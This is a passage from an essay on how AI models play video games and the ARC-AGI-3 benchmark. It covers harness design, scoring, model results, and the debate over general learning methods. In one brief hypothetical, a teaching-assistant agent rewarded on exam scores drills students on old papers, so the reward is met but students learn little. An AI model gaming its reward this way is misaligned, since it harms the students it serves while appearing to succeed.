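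In the repeat run, Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", the name of an item the player has to deliver, 141 turns before the game showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze credits about half of the model's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs. This transfer from text to play is useful, but it can't help with a game that nobody has written about. qingze therefore tested the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, whose map the model could not recite.

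At the other extreme, a harness can do nearly everything. In September 2026, Jev finished Pokémon Red in under a week, even though it can't read a screen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, the harness offered Jev a list of options with some facts about each, and Jev chose one. Claude Opus 5 watched the log and adjusted the options when Jev got stuck. The list of changes to the harness reached 474 entries, many of them responses to failures such as climbing the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. In another developer's project, Jev at first chose the buttons directly and never left the starting town.

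The Pokémon runs don't show precisely how much the harness contributed, because the model, the harness and sometimes the game all changed at once. Wang and colleagues measured this in Pac-Man by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing the harness. In both of their harnesses, software that knew the ghosts' true positions proposed routes and the model picked one. The improved harness checked more carefully that the player could escape after reaching a pellet, and it followed a chosen route to the end unless danger appeared. With three extra lives, the model cleared the maze in 62 of 64 games instead of 40. With no extra lives, it did so in 27 games instead of 7. All of these games used the same maze.

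Better models can need less help from the harness, as the FireRed run suggests, but they can also make better use of what it provides. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

### Coding as a well-behaved game

In early 2026, Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle published a position paper on why language models program well but play video games badly. They describe programming as a kind of game with clear rules, a definite goal and immediate feedback from running the code. Togelius calls it a "well-behaved game", Smith reports in *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*. Models have also trained on enormous amounts of code. Video games differ far more from one another, and according to NYU's summary, the models' training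 text contains few sequences of game states and actions.

Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that Togelius and colleagues predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model facing a game it had not seen. This fairly described the results on about a third of the games in *AI GameStore*, though models made some progress on the rest. The prediction was out of date by November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, using AutoPILOT, had won more than two-thirds of its real-time attempts across the 120 browser games in AFK-Bench, and a model using VISTA had achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The AFK-Bench result is weaker evidence about unseen games, because the model received a description of each game and its controls, and the games came from public websites.

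The paper also argued that successes on well-known games depended on software built for each game. This still describes Jev's Pokémon run well. But AutoPILOT uses the same harness for every game and changes only the description, task and controls. Claude's FireRed run also needed much less help than the earlier runs, apart from the memorised walkthroughs.

The contrast between coding and playing has weakened too, because a model can now play by writing code. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which four agents using Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs to control characters in Minecraft. After about 27 hours, the agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in a randomly generated world on the Easy setting. The researchers call this the first fully autonomous completion of Minecraft. However, the agents issued commands directly through a software library instead of using a keyboard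 and mouse. The result also comes from a single run, in a game with many guides online.

A model that writes a program to play a game still needs to understand the game. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), 13 models wrote complete programs to play 16 games. GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first at extracting the state of the game, but its programs ranked tenth at playing.

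The test that Togelius and colleagues propose remains unmet. An AI system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without having trained on them, after about as much playing time as a person would need. They described this as a challenge the field was "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". *AI GameStore* also draws on charts of top games, but it uses two-minute sessions of simplified versions, while a person may need tens of hours to learn a real game. SIMA 2 has played unseen commercial games, but only a few, and mostly on short tasks.

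Anyone running the test would have to decide what counts as success in open-ended games, which may have no clear way to win. The model might also have memorised advice from guides, which appear within days of a popular game's release. Using games released after the model's training data ends would help, as long as the model could not search the web while it played.

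## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, avoids the problem of memorised guides by making its own games and keeping most of them secret. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 hand-made puzzle games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by playing.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

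The benchmark is based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation, proposed it in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can increase a system's skill by giving it more practice. Agent57, for example, needed 41 years of game time to beat the human baseline on Skiing. A more intelligent learner would need less experience to get good at something it had not prepared for.

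The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI in the same way, as the ability to acquire any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can. The first two ARC-AGI tests measured this with static puzzles. Each puzzle had a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the player had to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses games because a learner in the real world usually has to look for the information it needs and often has to choose its own goals.

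### A grid of text instead of a picture

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic action, and later levels combine several rules.

The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic expectations, for example that objects persist, things bounce and some things pursue goals. Lake and colleagues had traced much of this knowledge to infancy. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 100-line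 solutions each would fail if a single 100-line program solved both.

People see the grid as a coloured picture, but language models receive it as text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can read a screenshot, and Fu and colleagues found that reading screenshots was one of the weaknesses on Atari. The model still has to find the objects itself by working out which of 4,096 colour values belong together, whereas Schema Networks and EMPA started with a list of objects. DQN's frames were not much bigger, but they were much messier. Like the grids in *GVGAI-LLM*, the text format also has the drawback of separating vertical neighbours, with a cell at least 64 places from the one directly below it.

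### Counting moves

A player's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can write thousands of words between moves without losing points.

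Squaring the ratio gives trial and error a low score, which matters because blind search can complete many levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing and only keeps a map of the screens it has reached and the actions it has tried. On six preview games, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. If a program like this takes ten times as many actions as a person, it now scores 1% for the level.

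The human figure comes from members of the public, usually about ten per game, who were playing it for the first time. At launch, the foundation used the second-best player on each level and capped the level score at 100%. In April it switched to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that using the median prevents a lucky early choice from setting an unreasonable standard, and that the higher cap prevents one poor level from spoiling an excellent game. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

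Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An AI that matches the human baseline on the first five levels but takes 100 actions on the last one, where the baseline is 10, scores (15 + 6 × 0.01) / 21, or 72%. An AI that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/21, or 48%.

The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In its data on the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. A score of 100% requires matching the median successful player on every level, so it is a much higher standard than average human play.

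Some testers probably gave up too soon. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. Finishing a game earned only $5, on top of a fee of at least $115 for turning up. With a larger bonus for finishing, people might well have averaged more than 48%.

### From below 1% to 100%

The 25 public games are easier than the rest, and anyone can study them. To show that a high score on them can mean little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. The foundation's official scores come from 55 *semi-private* games, which it uses to test models that run on their developers' servers. It keeps another 55 games fully private for its annual competition. These 110 hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones.

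At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs on the public games to find out why.

The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In a game about painting, Opus 4.7 identified by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another applied paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern. In another game, it completed level 1 in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It kept clicking in level 2, which required pushing shapes into place.

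Knowledge of other games also caused mistakes. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. In another, it correctly identified a mirror effect but kept changing its guess about what sort of game it was playing, with guesses including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. This is a kind of negative transfer, in which what a model has read about old games leads it to misunderstand a new one.

Scores then rose very quickly. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A second kind of harness, the *provider adapter*, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table gives scores on the semi-private games. They come from the foundation, mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the standard-harness scores from October onwards.

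| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Results* does not name the harness used for each score, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% is so far above its standard score that it almost certainly comes from an adapter.

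Most of the progress came from the models, since the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, The Decoder reports. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On average, it took about half as many actions per level.

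Some recent models cannot do this. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Mercury 3 Preview scored 88.5% on the first test and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be very good at inferring a rule from examples but poor at finding one by acting.

The competition shows a related shift from learning on pixels to using language models. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with a small convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. By June 2026, Tufa Labs had won a mid-competition prize from ARC Prize with a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code. The company then won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. The games and scoring had changed since the preview, so the scores are only loosely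 comparable.

### Why memory mattered so much

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers read through the model's attempts and found two problems with the harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model spends several pages working out that a key rotates a piece and that the piece must match a pattern in the corner. If its reply contains only the next move and a short note, then on the next turn it can see what it did but not the reasoning behind it, and it has to interpret the game again.

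The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, at most 42 grids fit. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, one of the public games. If a model took as many actions, the harness would drop its first moves before it finished the level.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its score is still below the average tester's 48%. OpenAI does not report how much each change contributed.

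GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, because OpenAI used the easier public games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly twice as high on those as on the semi-private ones. News coverage still compared the two figures as though GPT-5.6 Sol had retaken the lead.

The foundation later tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Each entry gives the score on the semi-private games and the cost of the run:

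| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Without its earlier reasoning, Astra did much better when it reasoned more about each move, presumably because it had to work out the game again each time. When it kept its earlier reasoning, the extra effort made almost no difference to how well it played. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

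Lost memory may also explain some of the failures from the spring. If a model loses the reasoning that led it to identify a mirror game, it may well treat Tetris as a possibility on the next move. This is a guess, because nobody has published a rerun of GPT-5.5 with its reasoning preserved.

### Rules and a private shorthand

ARC Prize highlights how GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and created a shorthand for tracking the position and planning its moves.

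Suppose a game has a block that slides until it hits a wall and changes colour whenever it crosses a line. A model could write "slide to wall; cross line = swap colour" and record the position as a few coordinates. It could then plan ten moves ahead without rereading thousands of cells. If a move had an unexpected result, it could identify which rule to correct. The notes take little memory, and they still apply on the next level, where the layout changes but the rules stay the same.

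Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. If a mirror runs down column *c*, an object in column *x* is reflected in column 2*c* − *x*. With the mirror at column 30, moving a piece from column 34 to 36 moves its reflection from 26 to 24. With this equation, a model can work out where both pieces will end up before it presses a key.

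EMPA relied on a vocabulary that its designers had supplied, whereas Astra devised a suitable notation for each game as it played.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI argued that the standard harness doesn't reflect how customers use its models, since ChatGPT keeps a model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. The foundation wanted to treat all models alike and give them no special help. In its view, a future AGI would not need extra software to approach a new task. According to The Decoder, Chollet conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but accepted them as long as the settings and costs are clear. By September the foundation was publishing both scores.

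Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes two further complaints about Astra's 99.9%. Many researchers pointed out that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, and two doctoral researchers at Stanford suspected OpenAI of hunting for the best result because a draft of its announcement gave 98.6%. Both figures appear in the foundation's results, one for maximum effort and the other for high effort. OpenAI may just have picked the better one, and the difference is too small to matter here.

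The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with one another, but the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember from one move to the next what they were trying to do. The adapter also contains no advice about the games.

Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University let the model search its own history by running Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

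The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen and fail on others. But neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the report lists as known to the builders, so the example doesn't really support that claim. Bp35 is also among the games people found hardest, so it may have been too hard for Opus 4.6. The jump on tr87 does show that the model could handle the text format in March, when its official score was 0.5%. The Duke approach has also done well since. Alexis Fox, who worked on that harness, and colleagues won first prize for the best paper in the 2026 competition with a system that keeps a complete history and lets the model search it with code.

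### Practice on similar puzzles

A developer could also prepare the model itself by generating thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and training on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written only in numbers, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned colours. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

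This strategy is less effective on the hidden games, because their mechanics have little in common with those of the public games. However, developers can study the 25 public games and hundreds of recordings of people playing them, and outsiders can't check what a model was trained on. Practice on similar games could teach a model useful habits, such as trying every key once and looking for a pattern to match, even though it wouldn't teach the solutions to the hidden games.

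AdA learned to adapt in much this way, but only within one family of worlds. Testing whether Astra's ability is broader would require secret games that don't use ARC-AGI-3's grid or controls. The Witness, a 2016 puzzle game that teaches its rules without words, has a suitable design, but its solutions are widely available online.

### Learning with fixed weights

ARC-AGI-3 provides much better evidence of adaptation in context than the commercial games did. The models' weights stay the same during play, and the semi-private games are secret, with no guides for a model to remember. The comparison of harnesses also comes close to the test of wiping the record of play. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved and 54.8% without it. A model that already knew how to play these games would have lost much less. The wipe was only partial because Astra could still keep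 notes, which may be why its score didn't fall further.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it meaningful progress towards generalisation but said that saturating the benchmark is not proof of AGI. The games are small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

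The models' efficiency also depends on whether one counts actions or money. Astra clearly learns from fewer actions than people do, but it is much less efficient by cost. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $15 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus if they finished it. People also had little reason to save actions, since the bonus was for finishing and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. Astra could reason at any length before each move.

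Turn-based play gives the models time to think before each move. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, but close to zero on the games in *The World Won't Wait* when they were run without pauses.

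## Will general learning methods close the remaining gaps?

The best language models now play ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games almost perfectly, but they still do badly at many real-time games. More training and computing power may fix that too, but researchers disagree, largely because they have different views on what a learner should start with: only a reward, internet text, video of the physical world, or some structure that people build in.

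### The 2015 expectations, eleven years on

The claim that language was where people still outperformed machines was reasonable in 2015 but has held up poorly. LeCun, who had called language the next big step for deep learning, said in October 2026 that language "turns out to be easy" but the real world does not, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

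The design claim was that general learning methods would not close the language gap without something built for language. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017. For each word, the network scores how relevant the earlier words are, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those words in proportion to their shares. For example, when the network processes "it" in "the robot dropped the vase because it was slippery", "vase" might score 2 and "robot" 0. Ignoring the other words, the vase's share would then be e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%, and the robot's would be 12%. The network learns these scores in training, and its design has no built-in categories for nouns or clauses and no rules for putting one phrase inside another.

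The transformer is a borderline case of a general method, because its designers built it for translation but it later worked on images and sound too. Karpathy told Patel that it resembles a piece of the brain's cortex, which can also adapt to different kinds of input. Cannell had made the same argument about the cortex in 2015, citing ferrets whose brains had been rewired. Cannell turned out to be largely right about language, and the forum critic who wanted networks shaped to fit sentences was wrong. Manning had expected that people who understood language would have to design the systems, but for the most part they didn't.

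Some believers in general methods were also surprised. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that the success of neural networks at language "wasn't expected", because language had seemed different.

Language models succeeded at difficult mathematics before they matched people at simple games. By the time of Sutton's interview, they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the average human tester on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, even with a harness that preserved its reasoning, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra closed the gap two months later.

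Neither side had predicted this order in 2015. The Atari enthusiasts saw games as an early stage and language as perhaps the hardest thing people learn. Those who thought language needed specialized machinery had even less reason to expect that a network without it would soon do research mathematics.

Sutton's explanation, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), is that mathematics has more in common with Go than with an unfamiliar game, because the rules of both are known. Lean, a program that checks proofs, determines exactly what each step of a proof leads to, whereas a player of an unfamiliar game has to find out what each action does. Mathematics also has a huge literature, and a computer can check many of the answers, so a model can practise almost without limit. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's observation that models trained with rewards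 based on such checks learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps.

Sutton and LeCun both mention Moravec's paradox, the old observation that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. The paradox fits the order of events but doesn't explain it.

### Computation and experience

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws an argument for general methods from 70 years of AI research:

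1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs.
2. This helps in the short term.
3. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, by searching or learning, eventually win.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should not build in even simple ideas about space or objects, whereas Lake and colleagues want machines to start with that kind of knowledge.

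This is a generalisation from a few examples. Sutton told Patel that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. Language models fit it awkwardly because they gained ability from enormous amounts of computing, as the fourth premise predicts, but did so by absorbing human knowledge. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said they are both a positive and a negative example, because human text made their growth possible but its limited supply will eventually hold them back.

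In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton propose replacing human text with data that an agent generates by acting, which improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They want agents to learn over months or years instead of within one conversation, and to get their rewards from measurable results instead of people's opinions of their answers. For a user who wants to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

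Silver and Sutton accept that the reinforcement learning agents that mastered Go, Atari and StarCraft never moved on from simulators, which have one exact reward, to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models worked on a much wider range of tasks, so most of the field moved to them. But Silver and Sutton argue that agents can now get plenty of real-world signals by using computers, and that feedback from users can correct a badly chosen reward.

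This may work, but AlphaProof is weak evidence for it. A formal proof is either valid or invalid, so AlphaProof is another success in a closed world with an exact reward. Silver and Sutton also suggest using exam results as a reward for a teaching assistant. That assistant might learn to drill students on old exam papers, and the students might not notice for months how little they understood.

Sutton doesn't claim that reinforcement learning already produces good transfer. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero was a general framework for training specialised players. Sutton replied that its designers had not been trying to build one agent that could play different games, but also said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Training finds a solution to the problems it uses, and nothing in the process favours a solution that will also work on others. The Pong agents that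 followed the wrong paddle are an example. DreamerV3 has the same limitation as MuZero on a larger scale. It learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, as Luo and colleagues report, but with a separate network for each.

"Anywhere" is too strong, because CoinRun agents solved new levels and SIMA played games it hadn't been trained on. Sutton attributes such successes to researchers who adjust their systems until they generalise, and OpenAI's researchers did get the CoinRun result by adding training levels. If Sutton is right, computing power won't be enough without new algorithms that make learning generalise well.

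### Language before trial and error

Universe's web agents failed because they rarely received rewards. Karpathy argues from this that an agent needs knowledge from another source before it can start learning by trial and error.

Karpathy told Patel that animals, which learn without reading anything, don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because of evolution. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but pretraining models to imitate the internet, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution", is a practical substitute.

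Patel objected that evolution can't supply much knowledge. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning. Karpathy largely agreed, and answered that pretraining does two separate things. It stores facts, and it builds circuits for solving problems and learning from the model's input. Karpathy suspects that the facts sometimes get in the way and would like to remove many of them, leaving a "cognitive core". GPT-5.5 mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout, which is a small piece of evidence that stored facts can get in the way.

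Sutton rejects language models as a starting point. He told Patel that prior knowledge must be about something that can turn out right or wrong, and that a language model has no standard of right and wrong answers. An agent needs to know what will happen, but a language model learns what a person would say. Patel replied that reinforcement learning can add the standard afterwards, as it has in mathematics, and that pretraining helps because the model then gets some answers right from the start. Sutton thought mathematics was too different from the physical world for this to carry over, and added that people who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it.

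Results since then favour Karpathy's order, at least for now. SIMA 2, which DeepMind was still building on in August 2026, starts from Gemini, whereas DQN started from random weights. Sutton also said that language models don't change in response to unexpected events. This is true of their weights, but GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC-AGI-3's hidden rules in fewer moves than the median person, which would be hard to do without revising its guesses as it played.

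The two camps have also moved closer together. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. AlphaProof also started from human proofs. The camps still disagree about whether a model whose weights stop changing can close the remaining gaps.

### Learning from video and action

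LeCun thinks text is the wrong main source. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture from April, compares the training text of a typical language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

text: 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

A person would need about 400,000 years to read the text, yet the child has taken in slightly more data through the optic nerves.

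However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from its data. By this measure, an hour looking at a blank wall counts as much as an hour watching someone cook. Children born blind receive none of this visual data but still learn to talk and reason. They do handle objects and move around, so LeCun could answer that experience of the physical world matters even if sight doesn't.

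LeCun also argues that the training method behind language models doesn't suit video. Predicting the next word works because the number of possible words is limited. But suppose a ball in a video is equally likely to bounce left or right, so that a certain pixel is equally likely to be white (1) or black (0). Predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 gives 0.5. Training therefore favours a grey smear in both places the ball might go. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun says that video generators hide this problem with made-up but plausible details.

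LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next image instead of the image itself. In its simplest form, with actions included, it tries to reduce

error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*x*′)‖²

Here *x* is the current image, *a* is an action and *x*′ is the image that follows. The encoder *E* turns an image into a list of numbers, and *P* predicts the next list. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. But an encoder that gives zeros for every image would have no error, so training needs a further condition that keeps the lists informative.

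The program plans by trying sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the summary of a goal image. MuZero also plans with summaries, but it learns them partly by predicting the rewards of one game. A JEPA model learns without rewards, so the program can use it to plan for a new goal in the same surroundings without retraining it.

The results so far are promising but modest. LeWorldModel, a small model published in March 2026, learned from pixels and succeeded in 96% of attempts at Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*. It also planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. Another model, V-JEPA 2, was trained on a million hours of video. Both models are still far from being able to clear a dinner table, LeCun's favourite example of something any ten-year-old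 can do. Investors have still put over $1 billion into LeCun's company, AMI Labs, Brown University (2026) reports.

Language models have since done some of what LeCun thought they couldn't. In the April lecture, he described intelligence as fast adaptation to new situations and asked why AI couldn't solve new problems at first sight by searching for a solution. He also said that agents based on language models had no way to imagine the effects of their actions. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was inferring the rules of unfamiliar games and using those rules to plan its moves.

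LeCun can fairly reply that those games are much more like text than a kitchen is, because their grids contain a limited set of symbols and the same action always has the same effect. The Korea Times reports that in October, after Astra's result, he told the Seoul event that there were still no robots with a ten-year-old's abilities and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. But if he replies this way, he gives up the general claim that language models can't adapt, and keeps only the claim that they can't adapt to messy, continuous surroundings.

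Game-playing research gives LeCun some support there. Gemini could do very little in SIMA 2's training games before it learned from recordings of play, and D2E's recordings of games helped with robot tasks. But SIMA 2 also benefited from Gemini's knowledge of language. According to 鉅亨網, LeCun's design would still use language models for language, code and mathematics, while a world model would predict the results of physical actions. LeCun expects everyone to see the need for a new approach by early 2027, but doesn't expect the solution to exist by then.

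### Structure that people build in

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI needs more innate structure. In a 2018 paper, he examined AlphaZero and its predecessors, which DeepMind had presented as learning from a blank slate. He objected that their designers had built in a good deal, including the method of searching through possible moves. If even systems presented as pure learning depend on built-in structure, designers should choose that structure deliberately. Marcus also thinks that people have innate structure, and that neural networks without enough of it generalise badly.

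Sutton would answer that search contains no knowledge of Go. The same search works for chess, and MuZero later learned to play both games without being given the rules. Marcus could point out that search is still built into MuZero. Sutton also accepts convolution in vision, although it builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both therefore allow some built-in structure but disagree about how much there should be and how specific it should be.

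Among game-playing systems, EMPA is the best evidence for Marcus's view, since its built-in vocabulary of objects and collisions let it learn simple games about as efficiently as people. But that vocabulary came from the language the games were written in, and GPT-6 Astra later worked out unfamiliar games without a built-in vocabulary.

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. Marcus (2026) calls the spread of symbolic tools and harnesses (the software around language models) "absolute vindication" of a 30-year argument for such systems. An overview from York University likewise holds that proof checkers such as Lean can supply the precision that language models lack. Much of this is true. For example, a better harness greatly improved GPT-6.1 Sol's results in live browser games. Luo and colleagues also find that broad pretraining lets models use more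 kinds of interface but doesn't remove the structure specific to each game.

Whether this proves Marcus right depends on who supplies the structure. In the Pokémon run with Jev, people and another model kept rewriting the list of options. In Praxis Fighter X, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the program that tracked bullets. The model needed a programming language that people had built, but that language contains nothing about spaceships, so Sutton could count the result as a success for general methods.

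In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus concedes that the neurosymbolic model he discusses was built for one purpose. He wants a general system that can work out what structure each situation needs, which is close to Sutton's advice to build in only methods that can discover structure.

### Which of the remaining gaps are about language?

A gap is linguistic, in the sense of the 2015 debate, if perfect command of language would close it. Moufarek and Bolton base their case for using EVE Online on four abilities they consider essential for advanced AI: continual learning, long memory, planning over months or years, and dealing with many other players. Tests on live games and robots also require quick reactions and physical skill.

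DeepMind's EVE programme starts with an offline copy of EVE Online and then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change. DeepMind would consider the live versions of EVE Online and the first-person game EVE Vanguard only once the agents' abilities are mature. Moufarek and Bolton report no results from agents yet. The offline copy is a limited test of dealing with others, because it excludes the thousands of players who make EVE's economy and politics difficult.

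**Continual learning** does not require language. Squirrels do it, as Sutton likes to point out, while a language model's weights stay fixed after training. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes to training. The first gives every weight its own step size, which the system learns:

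change in weight *i* = −α<sub>i</sub> × *g*<sub>i</sub>

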